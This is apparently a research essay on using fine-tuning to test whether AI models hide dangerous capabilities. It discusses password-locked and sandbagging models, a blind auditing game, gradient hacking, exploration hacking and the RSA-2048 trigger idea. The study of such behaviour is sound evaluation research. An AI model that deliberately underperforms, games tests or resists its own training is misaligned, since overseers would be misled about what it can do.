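# How far fine-tuning by an outside inspector can bound what an AI model is able to do

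## Capability bounds and what an inspector gains from fine-tuning a model

Fine-tuning is further training that an AI model gets after its main training, usually on one narrow task with a small set of examples. Companies use it to make a model better at a job. An outside inspector can use it as a test, because a model that does badly when simply asked to do a task will sometimes do well after a little fine-tuning. The inspector wants to know about the ability whether or not the model shows it beforehand.

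Suppose a state declares that its best language model cannot give expert help with a certain dangerous biological protocol, and a second state doubts it. Under an agreement between them, an inspector from the second state may train a copy of the model for one week on a guarded computer. On Monday the inspector asks the model 100 questions about the protocol, and it answers 20 correctly. Biologists from both states have agreed that 80 correct answers would count as expert help. On Friday, after several days of training, the inspector asks 100 new questions.

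The case is invented, but its one-week timeframe is realistic. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of Anthropic's models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

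A Friday score of 85 would embarrass the declaring state, although it could still reply that the model learned the protocol from the inspector. A Friday score of 20 is much harder to interpret, because the state owns and holds the model and can keep training it after the inspector leaves, with more time and probably better people.

### Weights, prompts and two kinds of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next fragment of text, or token. The main training run sets the weights. Today's leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

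When an inspector prompts a model, only the input changes: the inspector might give clearer instructions, add a few solved examples, or ask the model to reason step by step. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a theoretical paper on the limits of testing, Mahran (2026) concludes that fine-tuning therefore produces a different agent, while prompting does not. Strictly speaking, then, a score obtained after fine-tuning measures the new model, not the one the inspector started with.

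In supervised fine-tuning, the inspector supplies demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task done well, so someone must be able to write good answers. For each demonstration, the training algorithm (gradient descent) adjusts each weight slightly to make the demonstrated answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes the better ones more probable. This suits tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write, but the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the model produces at least occasionally.

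Training every weight is expensive. The computer has to store, besides the weights, the proposed change to each of them and some running averages, often at higher precision, and Thinking Machines put the usual cost at about ten times as many chips as it takes merely to run the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains a small correction to it:

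*W′ = W + γUV*

Here *U* and *V* are thin matrices and *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 correction to it needs one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than a hundredth as many. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that it cut the numbers to train on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of up to 10,000 and cut memory use to a third. An inspector with a fixed number of chips in a guarded room may be able to do only a LoRA run.

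When an inspector fine-tunes a model with LoRA and fails to elicit a capability, it matters whether full fine-tuning would have succeeded. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, but fell behind when the dataset held more information than the small correction LoRA trains could store. They explain the reinforcement-learning result by comparing the information in the training data with the size of the correction. If each attempt teaches the model about one bit (right or wrong), then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide 320,000 bits, and the smallest possible correction to an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million numbers in which to store them. This argument is persuasive, but their main reinforcement-learning runs used models of about that size, so applying the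 result to a model with a trillion weights is an extrapolation. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so equal scores need not mean equal changes inside the model.

How much of this an inspector can do depends on the form of access. In a hosted fine-tuning service, the weights stay on the owner's computers, and the customer uploads examples, picks a few settings and can then query the resulting model. The settings in OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* documentation include the number of examples per update, a multiplier on the size of the updates and, for reinforcement learning, the grader. With full weight access, the inspector runs the training, can rewrite the formula it minimises and can look at the model's internal states during training. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning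 on the evaluator's own data as "grey-box" access, and custom training formulas and full access to internal signals as "white-box" access. They add that an owner can grant white-box access through an interface or on its own premises, so that the weights never leave its servers.

The owner can also withdraw hosted access at any time. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on May 7, 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new jobs. An inspector who uses a hosted service also has to consider whether the training job ran as ordered, which is mostly not a concern for ordinary customers.

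### Three quantities behind the word "cannot"

The declaration in the example has at least three readings. Let *P* be the best score the model reaches with the prompts the inspector has tried. Let *L* be the best score it would reach with any reasonable prompt, including those that nobody has thought of. Let *T(B)* be the best score the owner could reach by training the model further with a budget *B*, which covers chips, data and skilled people. Then

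*P ≤ L ≤ T(B)*

The left-hand inequality holds because the inspector's prompts, if reasonable, are a subset of all reasonable prompts. The right-hand inequality holds for an owner who knows how to elicit the capabilities the model already has, since that owner can choose not to train. *T* rises or stays the same as *B* increases.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes the gap between *P* and *L* by informally distinguishing the capabilities a model *exhibits* from those it *possesses*. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words, a prompt that tells the model to imitate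 a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. If a suitable prompt exists but the auditor does not know it, the capability is hidden from that auditor. An ability like this, which the weights already support but ordinary prompts do not bring out, is called a latent ability. Elicitation is any effort to get the model's best performance.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers only what a user could extract through a chat window or what the model might do on its own. It leaves out abilities that light fine-tuning would bring out and that people with the weights, such as the owner in the example, could exploit.

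So the parties need to settle which quantity their agreement covers. If they care about what the public can get from a model that the owner offers as a service, the relevant quantity is *L*, because users will try far more prompts in a year than an inspector can in a week. If they want to keep a state from having the capability at all, they need *T(B)*, with a figure for *B* in the text. Without that figure the clause is close to meaningless, because a state with a big enough budget could build another model. *P* is a poor choice because it depends on the inspector's skill as much as on the model.

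The inspector's result is a fourth number, *F*, the score after the week of training. *F* is at most *T(B)*, as long as the owner's budget would cover repeating the inspector's week. *F* can be lower than *L* if the training failed to bring the ability out, or higher if it taught the model something new.

### What success proves and failure leaves open

Suppose Friday's score is 60. If the Friday questions were new to the model, the inspector has shown that some procedure can get a score of 60 from these weights within a week. That score is a lower bound on the model's capability, and later tests can only raise the bound. The two states cannot tell from it whether the model could score 80.

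Suppose instead that Friday's score is 20. One procedure has failed, but the inspector might still succeed with better demonstrations, more of them, a different update size, or a month instead of a week. An upper bound is a level the model does not exceed under stated conditions, so establishing one requires an argument that also covers these untried procedures. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but cannot, within the current paradigm, establish upper bounds.

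Mahran proves a related result about a model that can distinguish at least everything its evaluator can. If the model also knows how the evaluator sees things, it can work out which cases look alike to the evaluator and answer as though it could not tell them apart either. It can therefore imitate a weaker model exactly, with no trace in its behaviour. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that an ability is missing has to assume that the model cooperated. But the proof covers a fixed model, and fine-tuning changes the model to try to stop the imitation, whereas a cleverer test is only meant to detect it. Mahran's prediction that harder elicitation will not improve detection applies only to concealment that the elicitation leaves in place.

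Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation differently, as a procedure that does give an upper bound. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the bound depends on assumptions that the essay states. One is that the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. That looks safe in the essay's example, where a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists. It looks much less safe when an inspector with a week stands in for the state that built the model.

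### Why a model might score low

Five explanations compete for Monday's 20, and fine-tuning bears on them unequally.

A model may score low on a test because it refused to answer. Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests, and a refusal gets the same score as a lack of knowledge. Fine-tuning is good at removing refusals. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning undid safety training with very few examples, and Redwood Research suggests this works because "do not refuse" is a simple rule to learn. An inspector who has the weights can also run the model without the external filters that screen its text.

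A model may perform poorly because the inspector prompted it badly. Greenblatt and colleagues mention models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Fine-tuning helps with this problem too, because good demonstrations show the model what quality of answer is wanted. But it does not show what the model could do with a search engine or with software that lets it plan and check its work over many steps, so an inspector who spends a week only on training could miss those gains.

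A model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested countermeasures in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance. This training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score after training is poor evidence that a model was sandbagging.

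A model's owner may have hidden an ability from the inspector. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which concealed its cars' high emissions. They built a research version of such a model, the password-locked model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Because researchers know the ability is present, they can use a locked model as a positive control for an elicitation method and measure the method's miss rate, the share of cases in which it fails to find the ability. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often undoes the lock. But the lock had no defences against retraining, and Greenblatt and colleagues do not try to model a developer who deliberately deceives its auditors and might build in such defences. In a separate summary, Roger and Greenblatt write that AI companies that wanted to cover up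 capabilities "could probably rig fine-tuning elicitation".

The ability may also be absent, in which case the declaration is true. Fine-tuning cannot confirm this directly. A failed run is consistent with absence, but also with every explanation above that the run did not eliminate. If the run succeeds, the model may still have lacked the ability beforehand, because the fine-tuning itself may have taught it.

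### Hubinger's argument for fine-tuning

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues for trusting fine-tuning where prompting deserves little trust. He asks what one has to assume before relying on each kind of test. He mainly discusses capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried. A model's performance after training on a task is weak evidence of whether it would attempt the task unprompted, which he treats as a separate problem.

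Testing a model by prompting assumes that the model is not gaming the test. Nothing in a prompted test penalises a wrong answer, so a model that recognises the test can answer wrongly on purpose. Hubinger thinks the model would have the advantage in recognising it, since a sign of the real world can be easy to check and hard to fake. His example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is a model that waits to change its behaviour until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester could not produce them.

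Suppose the inspector collects multiple-choice questions on biological weapons, splits them at random, fine-tunes the model on one part and tests it on the other. This example is Hubinger's, and it closely resembles an inspection. When the model gives a deliberately wrong answer in training, gradient descent changes whatever in the weights produced it, including a disposition to underperform. The model also cannot underperform only on the test, because both parts come from the same pool. To keep underperforming, it would have to interfere with its own training, which Hubinger calls gradient hacking. For instance, it might commit itself to failing badly whenever it notices that its goals have changed, so that any small change to those goals raises the training loss. Hubinger considers gradient hacking very difficult, because the model would have to predict the effects of changes to its own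 weights, and he expects such tests to stay reliable until models are well beyond human ability. He makes exceptions for a model that can edit its own weights or keep a database of its commitments.

Reinforcement learning gives a weaker bound on what a model can do. A model can deliberately avoid producing good attempts, a tactic known as exploration hacking, and the algorithm then has nothing to reward.

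Redwood Research replies that Hubinger worries about the wrong failures and that more mundane ones are more likely. The best way for a model to do a task may be one no human would use, so human demonstrations would teach it a worse method. A handful of demonstrations may also be too few. And randomly splitting tasks into training and test sets guarantees little when there are few tasks. If ten tasks are split evenly, the one task on which the model underperforms may land in the test set, so the model is never trained on it. These concerns seem more pressing for a one-week inspection, since they can arise even if the model isn't trying to thwart it.

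Hubinger's setting also differs from an inspection. The adversary in his essay is the model, and his confidence rests on how hard it is for a model to steer its own training. An owner that wants to mislead an inspector has full control of the weights and as much time as it likes before the handover, and none of his three assumptions rules out tampering by the owner.

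## Recovering hidden abilities with a few worked examples

If an inspector suspects that a model can do more than its score shows, they can collect a few good answers, train the model to imitate them, and then test it on new questions. Most of the evidence that this works comes from positive controls such as password-locked models.

### From demonstrations to a score

The inspector first needs good worked examples for the model to imitate. Greenblatt and colleagues mostly used answers written by GPT-4, a stronger model than the ones they were testing. The evaluators in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used one Claude Opus 4 transcript per task, choosing a question that Opus consistently got right and the tested model consistently got wrong. In the biology example, there may be no stronger model that is both able and permitted to write the protocol, in which case human specialists have to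 write it.

Training then lowers a quantity called the loss. For a question *x* and a demonstrated answer consisting of the tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on,

*loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)*

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the demonstrated answer, given the question and the answer so far, and the sum is over all the answer's tokens. If the model already assigns every token a probability near 1, the loss is near zero and further training barely changes the model.

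One pass through the demonstrations, called an epoch, does very little when there are only a handful of them, so experimenters run many epochs. For any number of demonstrations *k* below 256, Greenblatt and colleagues tried 256/*k*, 512/*k* and 1,024/*k* epochs. A single demonstration was therefore repeated 256, 512 or 1,024 times, and a set of 16 was repeated 16, 32 or 64 times. The evaluators in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* ran 64 epochs on a single transcript. They set the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, by hand for each model, aiming for the model to start answering the chosen question perfectly about halfway through the run. If the rate is too low, the run ends before the model has changed much, and if it is too high, the model may memorise the transcript and get worse at everything else.

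Nobody knows in advance how many epochs will work best, so the evaluators saved checkpoints (copies of the weights) after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 epochs. They tested each one and kept the one that scored highest. Greenblatt and colleagues also chose the number of epochs by test score, averaged over three repeats.

Reporting the best checkpoint's score is reasonable when the aim is to find the most a model can do, but it slightly overstates the model's ability, since the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. On 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 points. The best of five such scores would overshoot the truth by 4 or 5 points on average if the errors were independent, and by less in practice because every checkpoint answers the same questions. An inspector who wants to defend a lower bound to the other state should pick the checkpoint using half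 of Friday's questions and report its score on the other half.

The test questions also have to be new to the model. For each task, Greenblatt and colleagues used 10% of the problems to prepare the weaker model that the locked model imitates, 40% for the locking, 30% as the pool for demonstrations, and the remaining 20% for scoring. If they had not separated the locking problems from the demonstration pool, they could have been eliciting with problems the model had already seen.

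### What one demonstration recovered in the 2024 study

Greenblatt and colleagues tested password-locked models on five tasks. The first two were 3,837 programming problems, all of which GPT-4 could solve, and 12,500 mathematics problems. In the third, which had 3,726 cases, the model had to explain why a piece of code was wrong. The fourth used 15,439 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects. For these four tasks they locked models from the DeepSeek and Mistral families with about 7 billion parameters (weights). They used the fifth, a toy task, for experiments on much smaller models. They scored each model by the share of problems it answered correctly, and the ceiling was the same model's score when the prompt contained the password.

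On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did not do much better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a whole written response is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. One letter out of four carries at most two bits of information, while a worked solution specifies hundreds of tokens. A model can also memorise the letter for one question without changing how it approaches any other.

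Each of these runs took about one hour on a single chip, so an inspector could do dozens in an afternoon for a model of that size.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often fell far short of their full ability, even with more demonstrations. The researchers think the locked models did better than Llama 7B because it is hard for a stronger model to copy a weaker one exactly, mistakes included. Anthropic had tested its Claude 3 models for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning them on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think the shortfall they found weakens what anyone can conclude from such a test. The same problem applies to a test by an inspector whose specialists would score 50 on the biology questions.

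Training on good demonstrations can also fail to recover a model's full ability. On the code-explanation task, the locked model never reached its full performance after training on reference explanations, however many it saw. It came very close when the researchers trained it instead on answers written by a strong version of the same underlying model. This is probably because the strong version had learned its style of explanation through reinforcement learning, and the locked model could not imitate the reference explanations well. An inspector would rarely have access to the strong version's answers, because they come from an unlocked version of the model under inspection.

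Greenblatt and colleagues also found that demonstrations from one subject usually unlock others. Training on one branch of mathematics recovered the others almost perfectly, training on code helped with mathematics in a model locked on both, and results on MMLU varied with the subject. This held even when each subject had its own password, which the researchers found surprising. One possible explanation is that giving right answers in general is a more prominent direction for the model to move in than giving right answers in biology specifically.

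They then tried training on a domain they had left out of the locking, but the lock had spread to it anyway. Their main text describes this training as not very effective, while a caption in their appendix describes it as about as efficient, per demonstration, as the ordinary case. Together, these descriptions seem to mean that training on this domain had some effect but offered no shortcut.

The models discussed so far were locked after ordinary training. Training this late may change a model only superficially, which would make the lock easy to undo. To check, the researchers used the toy task, in which a model with 18 million parameters applies a sequence of simple functions to four digits. They compared models locked after training with models locked from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to reach the same level, but a small number of demonstrations was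 still enough to unlock it. That is somewhat reassuring, though this model and its task are much smaller and simpler than a trillion-weight model planning a laboratory protocol.

There are two more reasons to think the study overstates how easy recovery is. The first is salience. The locked models had received specific training to be good at the task when the password was present, so the ability was unusually close to the surface. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that far more demonstrations may be necessary where a good answer is less prominent, which would make their results less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about deliberate ones. The second is an oddity. On two of the four tasks, training the locked model on *bad* answers, from the same weak model it was already imitating, slightly raised its score. Any disturbance, it seems, loosened the lock a little. The researchers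 calculate that this accounts for only a small part of their main result, but it suggests that the locks were somewhat brittle. (When they had a way to score answers but no good demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, less reliably.)

### Sturdier test models and unstable runs

In case earlier locks were brittle, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used test models designed to resist elicitation more strongly. It compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds chosen numbers to a model's internal activations as it answers, without changing its weights. According to the summary in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities, but steering failed on the sturdier models. Only fine-tuning worked on a coding task, so an inspector limited to prompts would have wrongly judged those models incapable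 of it.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) disputes the conclusion that editing a model's internal signals fails to recover hidden abilities. Its technique, grafting, edits those signals using guidance from a reference. On the password-locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, grafting closed 99% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance for one version of Mistral 7B, 94% for another, and 44% for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. It also recovered hidden abilities in code generation. The earlier conclusion therefore looks too strong, at least for multiple-choice questions, but the paper does not dispute that fine-tuning is the most reliable of the methods that change the weights.

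*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) found that two ordinary password-locked models scored lower after fine-tuning than when they were simply shown a few worked examples. The paper tested several methods on the Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, running each training method five times. One of the two password-locked models was a "base" model, and the other was an "instruct" model, which has had extra training to follow instructions. The base model scored 58% with five solved examples in the prompt and no training, 28% after full supervised fine-tuning, and 39% after LoRA fine-tuning. The instruct model scored 51%, 18% and 21% under the same conditions. The base model's 28% was an average, with a spread of plus or minus 17 points across the five runs.

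On the sturdier base model, the order reversed. Five solved examples gave 27% and full fine-tuning gave 58%, although a prompt that supplied the opening of the answer did as well as fine-tuning. On the sturdier instruct model, neither prompting nor fine-tuning exceeded 34%.

Fine-tuning missed most of the ability that the ordinary locked models still had. The researchers' own method recovered it, reaching 52% on both models with a spread below 2 points. This method trains small corrections to selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens), which are chosen by comparing the model's internal activity when it tries with its activity when it underperforms.

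These results differ from the finding that one demonstration was enough partly because the tasks differ. Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, the format for which the 2024 study also needed hundreds of demonstrations. They also drew their demonstrations from MMLU, whereas Hofstätter and colleagues built their released locked models around WMDP, a different set of questions on hazardous knowledge. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from training on one set of questions and testing on another. The instability is harder to explain away, because it also appeared in a second experiment, in which the researchers prompted ordinary models to underperform and then fine-tuned them. For one model with 32 billion parameters, full fine-tuning brought the average score on a set of science questions to 77%, but with a spread of 32 points, so a single run could have scored far from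 that average.

An inspector can repeat the run with different random seeds and demonstrations and keep the best result. This takes only computing time, and it gives a valid lower bound as long as the final score comes from fresh questions. A single failed run is very weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. A model that scores below chance on a multiple-choice test usually knows more than its score shows, so an inspector who sees such a score has reason to keep trying. The password-locked instruct model, for example, still scored 18% after full fine-tuning, while guessing among four options would give 25%.

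### A blind test with five models

In all these studies the experimenters knew which models were hiding abilities. The blind test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* comes closer to the position of an inspector, who would not know this. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tasks. A blue team of similar size received the models' weights and scores and had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew was not sandbagging, but could not compare the five with one another or try to identify the public model each came from.

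Two of the five were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on most tasks, and Oak only on a set of hacking exercises in which the model uses software tools to find hidden text. Maple, Baobab and Yew hid no abilities, but the red team had tried to make them look suspicious. Maple occasionally switched languages while reasoning. Baobab overused double negatives, as did Oak. Yew was the small reference model padded with layers that do nothing, so it looked like a model with 73 billion parameters that performed only as well as one with 8 billion.

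The blue team first had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and at 50% or less for each honest one, with evidence that a referee could follow. It judged four of the five models wrongly, and reported that only Cedar was fit for release. It was right about Oak, but mostly for the wrong reason, because it gave its highest probability of sandbagging, 92%, to a set of reasoning puzzles on which Oak was not sandbagging.

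The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, using up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. That is roughly two people working for one week, close to what the inspector in the biology example might have. The team chose to use one demonstration per task. It expected that one would be enough to bring back a hidden ability but too few to teach an honest model much, and it confirmed this beforehand on the reference model and on models from a practice game. Even with a single demonstration, it had to spread the work across eight chips because the larger models would not fit in memory on fewer.

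| Model | What it hid | Suspicion before training | Suspicion after training | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Ability on most tasks | 25% | 96% | Correct |
| Oak | Hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% | Wrong |
| Maple | Nothing | 91% | 49% | Correct |
| Baobab | Nothing | 92% | 92% | Wrong |
| Yew | Nothing | 95% | 95% | Wrong |

Two out of five is worse than chance, even though the elicitation worked every time. The next table gives percentage scores for tasks on which the models hid something, and for the most awkward cases in which they hid nothing. The researchers obtained some of these scores, including Oak's, only after the game had ended.

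| Model and task | Before | After one demonstration | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31 | 59 | 58 |
| Cedar, science questions | 37 | 54 | 45 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 100 | 96 |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28 | 64 | 41 |
| Baobab, science questions | 55 | 65 | none |
| Reference model, reasoning puzzles | 61 | 71 | none |
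| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 28 | 98 | none |

For Cedar, one demonstration consistently did slightly better than the password. This is the result that moved the blue team from 25% to 96%.

### Why the evaluators still got Oak wrong

The blue team ran out of time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, so it trained Oak on the reasoning puzzles and code completion instead and checked whether its score on the hacking exercises rose. The score did not rise, and the team's suspicion of Oak fell from 93% to 49%. The researchers later confirmed the pattern when one demonstration from the reasoning puzzles raised Oak's score on those puzzles by 7 points but did not change its score on the hacking exercises.

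The same method worked well on Cedar, where a single science demonstration raised the hacking score by 17 points and the tic-tac-toe score by 41. Transfer between subjects was also easy in the 2024 study, whose models, like Cedar, hid their ability broadly. That study found that separate passwords made no difference, which suggested that transfer would be hard to prevent. But transfer failed completely with Oak, which hid only one narrow skill.

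In an inspection, the declared ability in dispute is likely to be narrow, perhaps limited to one biological protocol, and the inspector may be reluctant or unable to train on it directly. If the inspector trains on harmless chemistry questions instead and the protocol score stays at 20, the two states have learned almost nothing about the model's ability with the protocol.

Training a model to stop refusing was also no substitute for training it on the task itself. The blue team fine-tuned the models on about 4,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests. Refusals dropped to nearly zero, but neither Cedar nor Oak got better at its hidden tasks, and performance on most tasks fell. Some earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden abilities this way, but the researchers point out that those studies often used training data much closer to the test questions.

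If the blue team had reached the tool-based tasks, it would probably have caught Oak, because a gain of about 35 points is hard to overlook. But that gain would have overstated how much Oak was hiding, since the password raised the score by only 13 points.

The other scores in the paper's appendix help to explain the difference. Oak scored 28 by default and 41 with the password. Llama 3.3 70B, the public model from which the red team made Oak, scored 56, so the preparation seems to have lowered Oak's score by about 15 points that the password did not restore. After one demonstration Oak scored 64, and a copy of the original model scored 63 after the same treatment. Oak's gain therefore divides into roughly 13 points that it was hiding, 15 that it had lost in preparation, and 8 from seeing one good example, which helped the original model by a similar amount. An inspector given only Oak's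 weights could not make this division, because it would have neither the password nor the original model.

### Gains in models that hid nothing

The blue team kept wrongly believing that Baobab was sandbagging, partly because one demonstration raised its score on the science questions by 10 points. But an honest model can also gain from one good example. One demonstration raised the reference model's score on the reasoning puzzles by 10 points, for example, and because that model was honest by construction, the team became less confident in the whole method. Transfer between tasks didn't distinguish sandbagging from honesty any better, since a coding demonstration gave the reference model the same 10 points on the puzzles.

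Tic-tac-toe was an extreme case. The opponent in that test always plays the same moves, so a model can win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration. Baobab went from 28% to 98%, which someone who didn't know how the test works could mistake for the recovery of a hidden ability. The demonstration had taught it the winning moves, so a proper inspection would need controls for this kind of memorisation.

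Leaving out tic-tac-toe, a threshold of 12 points gained would have separated the sandbagging models from the honest ones. The honest models gained at most 10 points, while Cedar gained at least 17 on the tasks where it was clearly hiding something and Oak gained 36 on its hacking exercises. But that threshold was chosen after seeing the results, and from only a handful of models. An honest model whose owner had never tuned it for the task could easily gain more than 12 points. Yew is also a warning about prior expectations. The blue team had no time to train it, and remained 95% sure it was sandbagging largely because it seemed too weak for an honest model of its size.

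The researchers conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers focus on removal. Whether an inspector can follow that advice depends on what the two states agreed. If the agreement limits what the model can do, Friday's score is the lower bound, whether the training uncovered a hidden ability or only tidied up the model's answers. If the agreement punishes concealment, the inspector has to show that the owner's model was hiding something, and a jump from 20 to 35 isn't enough to prove that.

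One-demonstration training recovered the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models in the final game, but two successes rule out very little. If the method had a miss rate *m* for such models, it would succeed twice in a row with probability (1 − *m*)², which is still 5% when *m* is 78%. The researchers say that their ten models, including those in the practice game, do not allow any quantitative estimate. The test was also narrow, since both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same public model and all the tasks had clear right answers.

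The researchers also describe a problem that grows as models improve. Many current models reason at length before answering, each in its own style, and fine-tuning on demonstrations written by a different model could disrupt that reasoning. This would lower an able model's score, and the inspector would see a failed elicitation.

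## Recovering hidden abilities without good examples

Training on demonstrations only works if somebody can write them. In the biology example, the model might encode more knowledge of the protocol than the inspector's specialists have, or do the task in a way no specialist would think of. In either case, the inspector can train the model on scores instead of examples, or work directly on its internals.

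### Why demonstrations run out

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning gives the model no signal towards the behaviour the inspector wants if none of the demonstrations contain it.

The password-locked models outperformed Llama 7B after training on its answers. This contradicts the claim in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, that a model trained by imitation can at best become as good as its demonstrator. But the models often stopped far short of their full ability. For example, training on answers from specialists who score 50 might raise a model's score to 60, and the inspector would not know that it could score 90.

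Even correct human answers may also be hard for the model to imitate, as on the code-explanation task in the 2024 study. This problem presumably gets worse as models find their own ways of working. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable for this reason once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of human demonstrators.

An inspector without good examples may still be able to mark answers, for instance by running code against tests or checking mathematics problems against an answer key. If so, the inspector can let the model write its own demonstrations.

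### Expert iteration

Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on their locked models, using only a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In their main method, expert iteration, the locked model first attempts 640 problems once each. The researchers pick the best 64 attempts, choosing at random among ties, and fine-tune the model on them as if they were demonstrations. The updated model then attempts the next 640 problems. They ran 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts in all.

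The method works because selection raises the share of correct answers in the training set. Suppose the locked model gets 5% of problems right. A round then yields about 32 correct answers, and random mistakes fill the other 32 places in the training set, so half of the examples are correct. If the model imitates them reasonably well, it gets more right in the next round, and once it passes 10%, the training set contains no mistakes. At a success rate of 0.1%, however, an average round yields less than one correct answer, and the model trains almost entirely on its own errors.

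The researchers also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two attempts at the same problem and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The model learns nothing useful from a pair if both attempts are wrong, so DPO also needs occasional successes. They also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but had trouble getting it to work.

Expert iteration and repeated rounds of DPO both recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanation. Their success depended heavily on the starting policy, which is how the locked model answers without the password. On mathematics, a model locked to imitate Pythia 1B, a small model that is very bad at the subject, failed to find good solutions, and training did poorly. When the researchers locked models to imitate a source of random tokens, training had nothing to reinforce. The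 one exception was a model with a random start that rose above chance after a single round of DPO. The researchers suspect this was due to the same brittleness that let bad answers loosen some of the locks.

These starting policies were probably easier to train from than those an inspector would find. Before locking, the researchers trained each weak model to imitate the strong one so that it would at least attempt the task. The locked model therefore began with answers of roughly the right form, some of them correct. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a real model with a hidden ability might not produce such answers.

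The marking can also go wrong. In the biology example, a specialist who spent five minutes on each of 32,000 attempts would need more than 2,600 hours, so a program or another model would have to do most of the marking. For the programming task, Greenblatt and colleagues tried using GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating of each answer as a finer-grained reward. This sped up training, but performance eventually fell because the highest-rated answers were not always correct code. An inspector with a flawed grader could end up with a model that scores well with the grader but poorly on Friday's questions.

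### The exploration arithmetic

Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt gives a good answer. If *p* stays the same throughout, the probability that *N* attempts all miss is

*(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)*

The table applies this to the 32,000 attempts of the 2024 runs. The last column gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one good answer, about 3/*p*.

| Chance of a good answer per attempt | Good answers expected in 32,000 attempts | Chance that all 32,000 miss | Attempts for a 95% chance of one |
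|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | Practically zero | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 | 4% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 73% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.032 | 97% | 3 million |

If a model has no ability at the task, no attempt scores and the reward curve stays flat. A model that has the ability but shows it once in a million attempts will produce the same flat curve 97 times out of 100. The inspector can't tell from the curve whether the ability is absent or the training never sampled it.

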